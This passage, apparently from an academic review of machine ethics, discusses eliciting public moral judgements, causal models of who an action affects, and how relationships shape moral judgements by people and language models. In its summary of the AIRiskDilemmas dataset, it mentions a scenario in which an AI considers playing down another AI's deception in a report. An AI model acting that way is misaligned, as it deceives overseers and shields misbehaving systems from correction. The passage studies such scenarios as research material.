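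Keswani and colleagues argue that a program acting for people should match how they decide as well as what they decide. They would leave out noise, such as a slip in applying a rule that the person has thought through. But a person's answer can change because of a slip or because they learned something, and a list of choices doesn't show which happened. Twenty interviews are too few to show how common each style of reasoning is, but they show that several styles exist, so a single formula for everyone would misdescribe some of the people interviewed.

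*Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026) reports on research led by Hadi Hosseini at Penn State, which gave several leading language models the same choices about who should get a kidney that people had faced in earlier studies. According to Hosseini, the models tended to fixate on a single factor, such as drinking habits, while people balanced several considerations. The researchers sometimes added the option of flipping a coin. The models almost never expressed indecision, although people frequently did.

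The coin result fits with the finding about close calls. A person who changes their answer from one day to the next might well have chosen the coin if the survey had offered one. The claim about fixation is harder to interpret, because Fetzer gives no figures and averages can mislead. If half of a group looked only at age and the other half only at drinking, the group would seem to balance the two, although nobody in it did. Ruling this out would require comparing the models with individual people. The comparison also tests how features are weighed more than how they are selected, since the descriptions had already reduced each patient to a few listed attributes.

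### Drawings, films and the missing attribute

One way to check whether a list of features is complete is to ask people what it lacks. Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) did this for driving decisions in *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles* and found that the answer depended on how they showed the scenarios. One group of 103 people, mostly students, saw plain black-and-white drawings, and a similar group of 101 saw animated films of the same situations. Both groups rated the relevance of ten attributes, including physical harm, moral responsibility and damage to the car, and could propose others.

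At the end, 52 of the 103 participants who had seen drawings said that the ten attributes fully covered the car's decision, compared with 65 of the 101 who had seen films. In low-risk scenarios, participants rated the relevance of preserving the car at an average of 3.81 out of 5 with drawings and 3.11 with films, while they rated physical harm as slightly more relevant with films.

Gros and colleagues take the higher agreement as a sign that films help people understand the decision. That could be right, but the films may also have made the list feel complete without improving it. They didn't prompt more people to suggest relevant new attributes, as eight people in each group did so. The films also made harmless situations look dangerous. People who watched them classed low-risk scenarios correctly in half of their judgements, compared with 60% for people who saw drawings. A viewer who is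 watching for a collision may stop looking for other considerations.

The evidence for an effect on completeness is weak. The difference barely reaches statistical significance (p = 0.045), and the researchers tested the two groups about a year apart. The films also differed from the drawings in colour, depth and detail as well as movement, so it is unclear which of these mattered. Still, only 16 of 204 people added anything relevant in either format, which suggests that asking people to complete a ready-made list is a poor way to find out what is missing from it.

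### The house that would not evacuate

Dennis and Fisher (2024) argue in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* that a program could still be wrong even if the survey problems were solved and everyone affected had approved the features and their weights. Their example comes from their own work on a program for a smart home.

The program followed the *principle of double effect*, a doctrine from Catholic theology about actions with both good and bad consequences. The principle requires, among other things, that the good outweigh the bad overall and that nothing bad serve as the means to something good. The developers gave a value of +10 to people being safe and −1 to the lights being on, because lighting uses resources. They also listed what causes what: switching on the lights lets people see, and people who can see will leave the house when the program starts an evacuation.

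The program's next case was a fire at night. Evacuating with the lights on had a total value of +9, so the good easily outweighed the bad. But people could get out only because the lights were on, and the lights counted as bad. The program therefore treated the evacuation as achieving a good end by bad means, and ruled it out.

Each entry looks harmless on its own. Most people would agree that safety matters far more than electricity, that lighting has a small drawback, and that people need to see their way out. Dennis and Fisher think that many people would have approved the model without noticing what followed from it, as the developers had. They now lean towards moving the −1 from the lights being on to the resulting use of resources, which changes nobody's values. The drawback is then a side effect and no longer a step towards safety.

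Dennis and Fisher argue that developers can't always solve this by questioning people more carefully, for example when a program adapts to its users' values while running. They recommend checking both that the program applies its ethical theory correctly and that it acts as it should in specific scenarios, such as any fire, by day or by night. For an uncrewed aircraft, they used software to work through every combination of available landing sites and confirmed that the aircraft would land on a public road only if there was no empty field.

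Scenario checks would have caught the error in the smart home only if someone had thought of a fire after dark. The argument shows that people can approve every part of a model and still reject what it does. This is a gap between their values and the program, and it doesn't show that their values are mistaken. The kidney simulations suggest responding to this gap by showing people the likely results, including the effect on patients with hard-to-match blood types, before asking for their approval.

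### Legitimacy as well as accuracy

The objections so far concern public answers as a measurement, which might be noisy, distorted by the format or badly translated into code. Another reason to ask the public is that people who live under a policy for allocating scarce organs may have a claim to take part in making it, even if a panel of experts would measure the moral facts better.

In *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion*, Awad, Anderson and colleagues (2020) suggest using citizens' preferences as a tie-breaker when experts can't reach a consensus. Experts often disagree on hard trade-offs. A German committee on automated driving, for instance, wrote that software may not always put the driver first, but that the driver's well-being may not come last either. Awad and colleagues argue that consulting the public in such cases produces a decision, promotes democratic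 values and makes people more likely to accept the technology. They also recognise that the public can be biased or poorly informed, and that a majority can impose its interests on a minority.

Their proposal therefore has experts choose the features and write short cases in which these conflict, while members of the public say what should happen in each case. A program then learns a principle from the majority's answers, using the Andersons' method of minimum differences for each duty, and expresses it both as a rule for machines and as a policy that people can read. However, the program learns only from the majority answers, so it cannot take account of the differences between individuals that Keswani and colleagues found.

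Letting experts choose the features strongly affects the result, as the proposal's own trial shows. Awad and colleagues used 16 dilemmas from the Moral Machine, and in every one the majority spared whoever was crossing the road legally. A single condition about legality would fit all 16 answers. But the rule the program learned also contains conditions about the numbers of women, men and young people spared, because the cases recorded those features and the learning method could use them.

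Awad and colleagues admit that the experts' choice of features is debatable and often biased, and can greatly influence the outcome. They suggest that citizens could help draw up the list and experts could then screen it, but leave the details to future work. Some screening seems necessary. Freedman and colleagues left out race because most of their respondents found it unacceptable. If most had approved of it, there would have been no reason to leave it out under the rule of keeping any feature that more people support than reject.

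The appeal to legitimacy answers the finding about instability fairly well, since voters also change their minds and elections still count. It gives the existing surveys much less support, because a claim to take part belongs to particular people. In kidney allocation, these include the patients and donors whose chances the policy changes, and workers on an online platform can't exercise that claim for them. If legitimacy is the reason for surveying people, those patients and donors should also have a say in the list of features, since a feature missing from the list can't affect any of the choices that follow.

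## How can a program work out who is affected?

Each question in the kidney surveys showed respondents the two patients affected. A new situation doesn't come with a list of those affected, and researchers have tried two ways to give a program one. In one, a person writes a *causal model*, a set of equations for what causes what, and states whom each event affects. In the other, a language model reads a description of the situation and lists the affected parties.

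### Equations for actions and consequences

Felix Lindner and Martin Mose Bentzen develop HERA, a software library that checks whether an action is permissible under a chosen ethical principle. It works on *causal agency models*. As Kuhnert, Lindner and colleagues, in *Perceived Difficulty of Moral Dilemmas Depends on Their Causal Structure*, define it, such a model has five main parts:

- *Actions*, such as throwing a switch.
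- *Background facts*, which the agent does not control.
- *Consequences*, each of which is either true or false.
- *Structural equations*, which determine when each consequence occurs.
- *Utilities*, whole numbers for how good or bad each outcome is.

In the standard trolley case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander throws a switch to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. The equations are one_dies := throw and five_die := not throw. Each death counts −1 and each survival +1, so throwing the switch totals 5 − 1 = 4 and doing nothing totals 1 − 5 = −4.

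In another case, an overloaded boat will sink and drown everyone unless the crew throws the biggest person overboard, which would save the other three passengers. The equations are `sinks := not throw`, `biggest_dies := throw or sinks`, and `others_die := sinks`. The biggest person dies either way, so throwing them overboard *Pareto-dominates* doing nothing, meaning that it is worse in no respect and better in at least one. Neither option dominates in the trolley case, because the person on the side track would live if nothing were done. Counting deaths alone would miss this difference, since both cases set one death against several. The program can detect it only because the model represents what happens to the same person under both options.

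Kuhnert and colleagues predicted that people would find cases like the trolley harder to decide than cases like the boat. In their 2017 study, 60 people recruited online compared three dilemmas in pairs: the trolley, the boat, and a pregnancy in which doctors can save triplets only if the mother dies. The pregnancy case has the same structure as the trolley case. For each pair, participants chose the harder decision, on the understanding that they should aim to save lives, and used a slider to rate how much harder it was.

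Participants split 30 to 30 on whether the pregnancy or the trolley was harder. They judged the pregnancy harder than the boat by 38 to 22, and the trolley harder than the boat by 44 to 16. The slider ratings showed no significant differences. The choices fit the prediction, but the evidence is weak. Kuhnert and colleagues report the 38–22 split as significant at the 0.05 level, although an exact two-sided test gives about 0.052. The boat was also the only dilemma of its kind in the comparison, so something else about its story could explain why people found it easier.

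### Stating whom each event affects

The basic model has outcomes and numbers but no list of people. Lindner and Bentzen (2018) add a list in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* to formalise Kant's rule that one must never treat a person merely as a means, but always also as an end.

Three new parts replace the utilities. P is a list of *moral patients*, the persons whom the agent must consider, including the agent. K is the *affects* relation, a set of entries that each contain an event, a person and a sign, which is plus if the event is good for that person and minus if it is bad. Finally, every action has a set of *goals*, the consequences that the agent is trying to bring about, which serve as intentions in this model.

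One event is a *but-for cause* of another if both happen and the second would not have happened without the first. The definitions are then as follows:

- An action treats a person as an *end* if at least one of its goals affects that person positively and none affects them negatively.
- Under Reading 1, an action treats a person as a *means* if the action, or something it causes, affects that person and is also a cause of one of the goals.
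- Under Reading 2, it is enough that something the action causes affects the person, whether or not this helps to achieve a goal.
- An action is permitted if it treats everyone whom it uses as a means as an end too.

An action can fail this test without hurting anybody. In one of Lindner and Bentzen's examples, Bob gives Alice flowers because Celia will be happy to see Alice's delight. Everyone gains, so a list of harmed people would not include Alice. But her happiness is a cause of Celia's, and Bob is aiming only at Celia's, so the rule forbids the gift unless he also makes Alice's happiness one of his goals.

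### Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

Lindner and Bentzen's trolley model numbers the people on the main track 1 to 5 and the person on the side track 6. The equations are survive1 := pull through survive5 := pull, and survive6 := not pull. Surviving affects a person positively, and dying affects them negatively. The goals of pulling the switch are survive1 through survive5.

Pulling the switch causes the death of person 6. To check whether this death is a means, the program sets survive6 to true while leaving the switch pulled, as if person 6 had escaped. The equations for the other five people depend only on the switch, so they still survive. The death therefore causes none of the goals. Because it is only a side effect, Reading 1 permits pulling the switch. Reading 2 forbids it because pulling the switch causes something that affects person 6, and none of the goals benefits that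 person.

The same notation can express a well-known variant without a side track, in which the bystander can push person 6 off a footbridge so that their body stops the trolley. The equations become hit6 := push and survive1 := hit6, and likewise for the other four. If the program cancels the collision with person 6, the five die.

| | Pulling the switch | Pushing from the footbridge |
|---|---|---|
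| What saves the five | The switch | The collision with person 6 |
| If person 6 escaped the harm | The five would still live | The five would die |
| Harm to person 6 | Side effect | Means |
| Reading 1 | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Reading 2 | Forbidden | Forbidden |

One person dies and five live in both columns, so a model that only counted deaths could not separate them.

The result depends on how the modeller divides up events. Suppose the modeller writes two events for the footbridge, one in which person 6's body blocks the track and one in which person 6 dies, and marks only the death as affecting person 6. Blocking the track saves the five, and would do so even if person 6 lived, so the death is a side effect and Reading 1 permits the push. To avoid this, the modeller has to recognise that using someone's body as a barrier already affects that person. This is a moral judgement, which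 the modeller gives the program as a single entry in K.

### Beliefs, lies and silence

People can also affect each other by what they say, and the effect depends on what they believe. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (Icard, Bourgne and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives a causal model two sets of facts, one for what the speaker believes and one for what is true. An utterance has a speaker, an addressee, a place in the conversation, a type (such as informing or asking) and a content. It is honest if the speaker believes the content and true if the content matches the facts. A speaker who tries to mislead someone but happens to say something true has told an "erroneous lie".

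Their example comes from Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, set in the Spanish Civil War. Interrogators ask Pablo where his comrade Ramon is hiding. Pablo thinks Ramon is at his family's house, so he names the cemetery instead. But Ramon is at the cemetery, and the interrogators kill him.

The program runs the same causal rules on each set of facts. With Pablo's beliefs, the interrogators search an empty cemetery and punish Pablo for lying, which has a utility of −3. With the true facts, Ramon dies, which has a utility of −4. The person harmed changes from Pablo to Ramon although the action and the rules stay the same, so it matters whose beliefs the program uses to work out who is affected.

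The framework is less useful for showing how a lie or a silence wrongs someone. A lie can hurt people through the events it causes, as it does here, but the rule that marks a statement as dishonest includes only the speaker and the content, not the person deceived. Pablo can also stay silent, and in the model this harms Pablo, whom the interrogators punish for refusing to answer. The ward case is different because nobody has told the patient anything and the patient hasn't asked.

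A modeller could add an event such as "the patient remains unaware" and give it a negative utility. Icard and colleagues allow for something like this when they mention the view that knowledge is valuable in itself. Representing that view would require explicit events for a lie's effects on what people know. The modeller would again have to decide that being kept unaware is bad for the patient before the program could include it.

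### Asking a language model for the list

A trained person needs time to write a causal model, but a language model can list the parties in a plain description within seconds. Two research teams have included this step when building datasets of dilemmas.

In *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?*, Kumar and Jurgens (2025) built UniMoral, a collection of moral dilemmas in six languages, from psychological tests and Reddit posts. To get two possible actions for each dilemma, they first prompted a language model to identify the "immediate key stakeholders" in the scenario and give each one's emotions, needs, biases for and against, and social influence. They then gave the model this list along with the scenario and prompted it for the two most apparent actions. They used a third prompt to add a hint of each action's drawbacks.

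In one dilemma, a police officer called Kevin must decide whether to arrest his cousin on weak evidence while the real criminal may be at large. When describing the option of holding off, the model mentions the risk that the criminal will claim more victims. The scenario includes no such victims, so the model can add people who aren't in the description. It is unclear whether it added them when listing stakeholders or in response to a later prompt. The words "immediate" and "key" in the prompt steer the model away from distant or minor parties, but the prompt doesn't define either word.

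Kumar and Jurgens compared candidate prompts by hand on a small set of English examples and checked the translations. They report no human check of the stakeholder lists. The people who answered the dilemmas saw the finished options rather than the lists, so they could not have noticed if somebody was missing.

AIRiskDilemmas is a set of 3,000 dilemmas that a future AI system might face. Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, used a language model to write them and to name the values that support each action. For each value, the model then labelled an *agent*, who acts, and a *target*, who is acted on. In one dilemma, an AI system has evidence that a second AI is deceiving people, but vulnerable patients depend on the second AI for healthcare. The first must decide whether to play down the risks in its report. The model labelled the target of both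 "healthcare access preservation" and "truth-telling" as human, although the first value presumably concerns the patients and the second the people who read the report. The label has no plus or minus sign, unlike the affects relation.

The model's instructions define a target broadly enough to include groups and the environment, but the answer format accepts only "AI" or "human". The model would have to label a river or a laboratory mouse as one or the other.

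The labels matter because Chiu and colleagues based a finding on them. Across ten models, justice ranked on average 6.9 places higher among 16 values when the target was human than when it was an AI, while communication ranked 6.3 places higher when the target was an AI. Two annotators checked 150 dilemmas, rating how well each value supported its action. The ratings averaged 4.25 out of 5, with fairly good agreement. The annotators did not check the targets, some of which are debatable. For instance, the model gave "AI safety assurance" an AI as its target, although AI safety is mainly supposed to protect people. A few such errors would hardly matter, but consistently labeling some values one way could produce part of the difference in rankings.

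### The ward with later patients

The ward case can show what a causal model adds to a list of names. Suppose the nurse confused two drugs because their boxes look alike, and the hospital will store them apart once somebody reports an error. Suppose also that a report makes the nurse lose the contract and reveals the manager's old mistake. In Lindner and Bentzen's notation, the events are as follows.

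| Event | Happens if | Affects |
|---|---|---|
| patient_informed | report | The patient (+) |
| contract_lost | report | The nurse (−) |
| visa_lost | contract_lost | The nurse (−) |
| mistake_hidden | not report | The manager (+) |
| mixup_repeated | similar_boxes and not report | Later patients (−) |

The opposite of each event affects the same party in the opposite way. The goals of reporting are to inform the patient and prevent another mix-up, while those of silence are to save the nurse's contract and keep the manager's mistake hidden. The model leaves out the friendship and the promise, which would require representing relationships and past events.

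Reading 1 permits reporting because the nurse's loss is a side effect. The patient would learn of the error even if the nurse kept the contract. Reading 2 forbids reporting because it harms the nurse and the manager, and neither benefits from the goals of reporting.

Surprisingly, staying silent is permissible under both readings. Lindner and Bentzen get the same result for a man who lets a woman drown when he could have saved her. In the ward model, every equation depends on whether the manager reports. If the program cancels the act of staying silent without adding a report, nothing changes, so silence causes nothing and treats nobody as a means. Had the modeller written `patient_unaware := stay_silent`, silence would have caused the patient's ignorance and Reading 2 would have forbidden it. Because the manager must either report or stay silent, the two versions of the equation describe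 the same outcomes, yet they lead to opposite verdicts.

For the drowning case, Lindner and Bentzen add a *meritorious principle*, which picks the permitted action whose goals benefit the most people. Under Reading 1, the manager may either report or stay silent, so the principle applies. The goals of reporting benefit the patient and "later patients", and those of silence benefit the nurse and the manager, so the two actions tie at two each and the manager may choose either. Silence would win by two to one if nobody had thought of the later patients, and reporting would win by 31 to two if the modeller had listed 30 of them separately.

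### Parties who are hard to list

The model can include the later patients even though nobody knows their names, because it needs only a label for them. It is harder to think of them in the first place. Lindner and Bentzen intend their models to represent what the agent considers possible, and they do not require an agent to consider people she was unaware of. This makes sense for judging whether the agent used someone. It is less suitable for finding out who is affected, because a manager who never thinks about later patients will have fewer people to account for.

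A modeller has to decide how many entries to make for a group, and its members may also fare differently. If storing the drugs apart slowed down emergency treatment, for example, some later patients would be worse off. The modeller could give the group both a plus and a minus, but then a goal would affect the group negatively, so the action could not count as treating the group as an end. Splitting the group would solve this, but someone would have to know which patients would be worse off.

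Future people can be even harder to represent. A model uses the same list P for every action, which works if the same people will exist whatever the agent does. But a fertility clinic's choice of which embryo to implant determines which child is born. If a child exists under only one of the options, it is unclear what a plus or a minus for that child would be measured against.

Lindner and Bentzen define moral patients as persons, so their models exclude animals. The mathematics would work just as well if the list of patients included animals.

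People who are only at risk fit badly into a model where every event is either true or false. Similar boxes might cause another mix-up once in several thousand doses. If the modeller includes that mix-up, later patients count as certain victims, and if not, the model leaves them out. The Andersons' early program JEREMY avoided this by taking the likelihood of each effect as an input. A modeller could also add an event such as "exposed to a risk", which is certain to occur. But whether exposure alone affects someone who never comes to harm is a disputed moral question.

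### Where should the list stop?

Better extraction would help with some of these cases. A language model that reliably listed later patients would be useful to a busy manager. But even a complete account of causes and effects would not settle who belongs on the list, because almost any action affects a great many people. A report in the ward affects the nurse's family, the colleagues who cover the empty shifts and whoever gets the job next. Somebody has to decide which of these effects count, and two people who agree on every fact may disagree. Whether an animal can feel pain is a scientific question, and the answer may change a person's mind about including it, but whether its pain counts in the decision is still a moral question. A model trained to reproduce the lists that people write would also reproduce their judgments about whom to include.

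A program could list everyone and leave the weighing step to discount minor effects. Listing too many people is probably a safer mistake than listing too few, but it can make the program too strict. Under Lindner and Bentzen's rule, an action must pass the test for every person in P. If the goals and equations stay fixed, adding a person can turn a permitted action into a forbidden one, but never the reverse. Lindner and Bentzen accept that the rule is demanding, and note that it requires a passenger to include the taxi driver's earnings among their own goals. Under Reading 2, hardly any action would pass if the list were long enough. Long lists may also make it harder for a language model to pick out what matters, as irrelevant detail did in the tests by Kilov, Hendy and colleagues.

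Causal models have an advantage here over verdicts in free text. A HERA file lists those affected in a field called "patients", so anyone who opens the ward file can see who is listed and object that later patients are missing. The patient is unlikely to open it, because they don't know about the error.

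## How can relationships be represented?

A list of affected parties shows who has a stake in a decision, but not how they relate to each other. Adding an entry such as "friend involved: yes" doesn't record who the friend is. In the ward case, the manager is friends with the nurse who made the mistake, which gives the manager a reason to protect the nurse. If the manager were friends with the patient instead, the friendship would be a reason to disclose the mistake. The entry would be the same in both cases, so a program that receives only the entry has to treat them alike.

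### From lists to links

A *directed, labelled link* has a start, an end and a label for the kind of relationship, as in "manager → supervises → nurse". People and the links between them form a graph. The direction matters because a nurse who supervised the manager would be in a different position.

The number of possible links grows quickly with the number of people. There are n × (n − 1) ordered pairs of n people, so r kinds of tie give r × n × (n − 1) possible links. With five kinds of tie, four people have 60 possible links and ten people have 450. A flat list can hold the 60 links as yes-or-no entries, but those entries have more than a billion billion combinations. Each link is also a separate entry, so a program that has learned what follows from "person 1 employs person 2" has learned nothing about "person 3 employs person 4". Renumbering the people also changes the list, even though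 the situation is the same.

Logical rules avoid this by using variables, which can stand for anyone. For example, a designer could write:

conflict_of_interest(X, Y) if supervises(X, Y) and friend_of(X, Y)

This one rule covers every pair of people in every case. The ward has three people and three kinds of tie, so there are 18 possible links, and five of them are present.

| From | Link | To |
|---|---|---|
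| Manager | is a friend of | Nurse |
| Nurse | is a friend of | Manager |
| Manager | supervises | Nurse |
| Manager | is responsible for the care of | Patient |
| Nurse | is responsible for the care of | Patient |

The rule finds a conflict of interest between the manager and the nurse. If the manager's friend is the patient instead, two links move, the rule no longer applies, and the program can treat the friendship as a reason for disclosure.

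The other 13 links are missing, but the nurse and the patient, for example, could still be friends without the manager knowing. A careful designer would therefore let a link be "unknown" as well as present or absent. Some facts also involve three people, as when the manager hides the error from the patient for the nurse's sake. A link joins only two, so the designer would have to give the concealment its own node in the graph and link each person to it.

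### Truth-Teller

Bruce McLaren and Kevin Ashley built a program on this kind of structure in the 1990s. Truth-Teller compares two dilemmas about whether to tell the truth and writes a short text about their similarities and differences. It draws on *casuistry*, an approach that handles hard moral cases by comparing them with clearer ones. McLaren and Ashley (1995), in *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER*, describe what the program needs to know about each case:

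- The *actors* are the truth teller, who has to decide, the truth receiver, who would hear the truth, and anyone else whom the decision affects.
- The *relationships* come from a hierarchy of about 80 types. Some are specific, such as being someone's attorney, and others are more abstract, such as high-trust and authority relations.
- The *actions* are telling the truth, not telling it and sometimes a third option. A son who knows of his father's affair could talk to his father before deciding whether to tell his mother.
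- The *reasons* each support an action and name who benefits. Every reason falls under fairness, veracity, producing benefit or avoiding harm.

In one comparison, a young lawyer named Victor must decide whether to tell his client that he has never handled the kind of complex transaction the client needs. In the other case, Terry, who coaches a children's baseball team, discovers in mid-season that the star player is three months over the age limit and must decide whether to ignore this.

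The program first aligns the two cases. Victor's client has a right to know that Victor is inexperienced, and Terry has a reason to enforce the rules of the game. These reasons differ, but both fall under fairness, so the program matches them. Terry's wish to set an example of honesty for children has no counterpart in Victor's case.

The program then qualifies the reasons, which means working out how strong each one is. It marks Victor's fairness reason as involving high trust and duty, because it concerns a professional adviser and a client. It marks Terry's as only average, because a coach has no such relationship with players on other teams. One reason is stronger than another if its consequences are more critical, or if it rates higher on at least one of trust, duty, altruism and principle and lower on none. Victor's fairness reason is therefore stronger. If his relationship with the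 client involved only ordinary trust, the two reasons would be equally strong. The relationship affects how much the fairness reason counts, rather than being a separate reason for telling the truth.

In the last two phases, the program selects points for its argument and writes the text. For Victor and Terry, it gives arguments for both sides, citing the client's trust on one and the example to children on the other. When it compares Victor with Josh, whom a murderer has asked for the address of his ex-wife, it reports that the cases are hard to compare because a life is at stake only in Josh's.

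Five ethicists graded the results from 1 to 10. They read 20 texts by the program about randomly chosen pairs of cases, mixed with one by a graduate student in medical ethics and one by a law professor. They also graded, as a set, five comparisons of Victor's case with other cases.

| Mean grade | Reasonableness | Completeness | Sensitivity to context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program, 20 separate texts | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
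| People, 2 texts | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| Program, five texts on Victor as a set | 6.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |

This result is respectable for 1995, and two of the program's texts scored higher than one of the human texts on all three grades. But two human texts are too few for a real comparison, and they discussed different pairs of cases from the program's texts. One of the graders, Carson Strong, wasn't a complete outsider, because he had devised a method of comparing cases that McLaren and Ashley wanted their program to move towards. The ethicists graded whole texts, so the grades do not show how much the relationship links contributed. McLaren and Ashley could have tested this by removing the links and having the ethicists grade the resulting texts.

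Several of the ethicists complained that the program never considered what would follow if the facts were different. Some also questioned its broader matches, such as treating professional status and financial gain as the same general kind of benefit.

### Relationships as expectations

Truth-Teller's designers decided for themselves how much trust and duty each relationship involves. In *How social relationships shape moral wrongness judgments*, Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) instead describe a relationship by how far members of the public said it should serve each of four functions. *Care* means giving help without expecting anything in return. *Reciprocity* coordinates people of roughly equal standing, and *hierarchy* coordinates people of unequal standing. *Mating* covers sexual partnership.

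In the first survey, 423 people, representative of the United States by age, race and gender, rated 20 relationships for hierarchy, reciprocity, care and mating. A score of zero was neutral. Boss and employee averaged 85 for hierarchy, 29 for reciprocity, 8 for care and −92 for mating. Housemates averaged −4 for hierarchy, 87 for reciprocity, 25 for care and −52 for mating. Each relationship is therefore represented by four numbers, which describe the pair rather than either person.

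Earp and colleagues predicted that people would judge an action more harshly if it undermined a function the relationship ought to serve. They chose 12 everyday actions, such as seeing someone crying and walking away, with the help of 15 judges. The judges rated how much each action would weaken each of four functions, leaving aside whether the action was wrong. A new group of 1,320 Americans then rated how wrong the actions were from 0 to 100. Each person rated all 12 actions within one of ten relationships, and none knew about the four functions.

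The prediction held. The model combined expectations with information about how common each action was and how narrowly it targeted one function, and it accounted for 63% of the variance in average wrongness ratings. Expectations alone accounted for 30%, compared with 8% for how common the action was.

A single number for closeness is probably not enough to represent a relationship. Earp and colleagues also tested closeness, how much the two people depend on each other, and whether they are genetically related, and none of these significantly predicted the wrongness ratings. The model with expectations explained 69% of the variance in this comparison, while each rival model explained 44%, presumably because of other variables in the models.

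Other findings suggest why closeness does badly. *Do Social Relationships Influence Moral Judgment?* cites evidence that people think worse of someone who abuses family members than of someone who abuses friends or coworkers. Yet they accept cruel remarks about their weight from parents that would be taboo from colleagues. A closer tie makes one act worse and the other more acceptable, so a single closeness score that always shifts judgment in the same direction can't represent both effects.

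The four functions did not predict moral judgments equally well. Pairs of relationships that differed more in expected care also differed more in how people judged failures of care (a correlation of 0.50). The correlation was 0.69 for mating and 0.29 for hierarchy, but −0.10 for reciprocity, which is effectively none. The mating result was fairly easy to predict, since participants saw little wrong with actions such as refusing sex except between romantic partners. These figures include the corrections in *Author Correction*, where Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues (2024) fixed a series of reporting errors and said that their conclusions still held.

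They think the failure occurred because "reciprocity" covers two different things. Business partners keep track of who owes what, while friends respond to each other's needs without counting. *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms* replaces the category with a "transaction" function for tit-for-tat exchange. If the explanation is right, a program should not use one reciprocity score for both a supplier and a friend.

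These scores have two limits for use in a program. All the participants were American, and expectations vary between countries. In earlier research that Earp and colleagues discuss, American wives thought a husband should care more for his wife than for his mother, while Egyptian wives thought the reverse. Each participant also judged only one relationship at a time, but the ward manager is both the nurse's friend and the nurse's boss. The scores for friends and for bosses don't measure what people expect of someone who is both, and their average might not fit either relationship.

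### Five labels

Some researchers use much coarser categories. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav et al., 2026) uses ethical dilemmas to test whether language models can predict their own choices. The researchers combined six moral conflicts, five relationship types, five settings and five complications into 750 dilemmas, and kept the 196 on which three models disagreed strongly enough. The relationship types were stranger, intimate (spouse, sibling or child), transactional (boss, employee or client), adversarial, and vulnerable (child, elderly person or sick patient).

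These labels don't show which side of a relationship the decider is on, so a dilemma about one's boss gets the same label as a dilemma about one's employee. A child can fit both the intimate and vulnerable labels, and none of the definitions mentions friends. Vulnerability isn't a relationship, since a person can be ill without having any tie to the decider. The transactional label also combines relationships that Earp and colleagues found to differ. When they grouped relationships by expectations, boss and employee were in the same group as teacher and student, while customer and seller were in a group with housemates and strangers.

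None of this does much harm to the labels' original purpose, which was to give the dilemmas variety, because the models read the full story. But Naphade and colleagues also stored the labels so that researchers could analyse subgroups. The labels don't separate bosses from employees, so anyone who used them to measure how choices depend on relationships would be averaging over the two.

### Changing only the tie

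Language models can read a relationship directly from the text, but this doesn't show that the relationship affects their answers. Two experiments from 2026 test whether it does by changing the relationship and keeping the rest of the case as constant as possible.

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) concerns a witness who must decide whether to report a crime, much as the ward manager must decide about an error. The wrongdoer is a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a family member. The crime is assault, burglary or fraud, at one of four levels of severity. The researchers asked six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three questions about each case: whether it is right to report, whether people do report, and "Do you report?" Including variations in wording, there were 1,296 prompts.

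The models predicted that people would report about half the time, and less often when they were closer to the offender. When asked what was right or what the models themselves would do, they chose reporting more than 90% of the time on average, and the relationship made little difference. For example, when a best friend broke into a house, o3-mini answered that reporting was right but that people would not do it. It mentioned loyalty and betrayal in explaining that prediction.

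The main template for these prompts describes the witness's tie to "the person involved". In an assault, this could mean the attacker or the victim, and the flat entry "friend involved" has the same ambiguity. At least one other version of the prompt avoids this with the wording "the one responsible". The models may have interpreted both versions as the researchers intended, but checking this would require comparing the two wordings.

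The accuracy of the predictions about people is also uncertain. Four annotators labelled 80 of the cases, and the models' predictions correlated well with their labels. But the annotators judged whether each case *should* be reported, not whether people would report it.

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, put the tie somewhere else. In one of their scenarios, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The relational version replaces the hostages with the decision-maker's own family. They measured the shift in each model's answers as

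shift = P(break the rule | changed case) − P(break the rule | original case)

They tested 22 models on 178 such changes, and on other changes that spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule or described suffering more vividly. Most shifts were 5 to 15 percentage points towards breaking the rule. Of the three kinds of change, the relationship had the smallest average effect on the models. In a survey of 132 people on 20 scenarios, it had the largest effect, at 12.2 points, compared with 10.5 for vivid suffering and 8.3 for explicit benefits.

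Matching the average human shift would still not be enough, because a model could shift its judgments in the wrong cases. Sauter and Schirmer compared shifts scenario by scenario for the best-matching model from each of six providers. For relationship changes, the models' shifts correlated with people's at between 0.09 and 0.43, though these are rough estimates from 20 scenarios. The experiment also had no control that changed a morally irrelevant detail, so rewording alone may explain part of a shift, although it is hard to see why rewording would push nearly every model towards breaking rules.

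The two experiments seem to disagree about how much ties matter to models, but they differ in more than the position of the tie. Sauter and Schirmer chose dilemmas without an obvious answer and sampled each one 60 times, which can reveal a small change in probability. The crime cases have a fairly clear expected answer, so a friendship was less likely to change it.

Sauter and Schirmer also examined the internal activations of one small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They subtracted the activations for the original cases from those for the relational versions and averaged the differences, giving more weight to cases where the change had pushed the model towards breaking the rule. Adding this average to the model's activations made the model more sensitive to relationships, and subtracting it made the model less sensitive. This shows that the relationship has an effect inside the model that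 researchers can adjust, but not that the model represents who is related to whom, because the weighting favours whatever pushes the model towards breaking rules.

### Should a tie count at all?

Whether a model *should* change its judgement when a stranger becomes a friend is a moral question. Impartialists hold that everyone's interests count equally. Utilitarians, for example, want to maximise welfare without favouring friends or family. Partialists hold that some ties create moral reasons of their own. In an example from Earp and colleagues, people blame a mother who doesn't feed her hungry child far more than a restaurant owner who doesn't feed someone who can't pay.

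Impartialists can accept the judgement that a mother should feed her own child. They can argue that children do better when particular adults are responsible for them, so everyone benefits if parents generally feed their own children. Partialists reply that this gets the mother's reason wrong, and that she should feed the child because it is hers. The two views can lead to different actions if the same food would save two children of strangers. An impartialist then has to explain why the mother may still choose her own child, or conclude that she may not.

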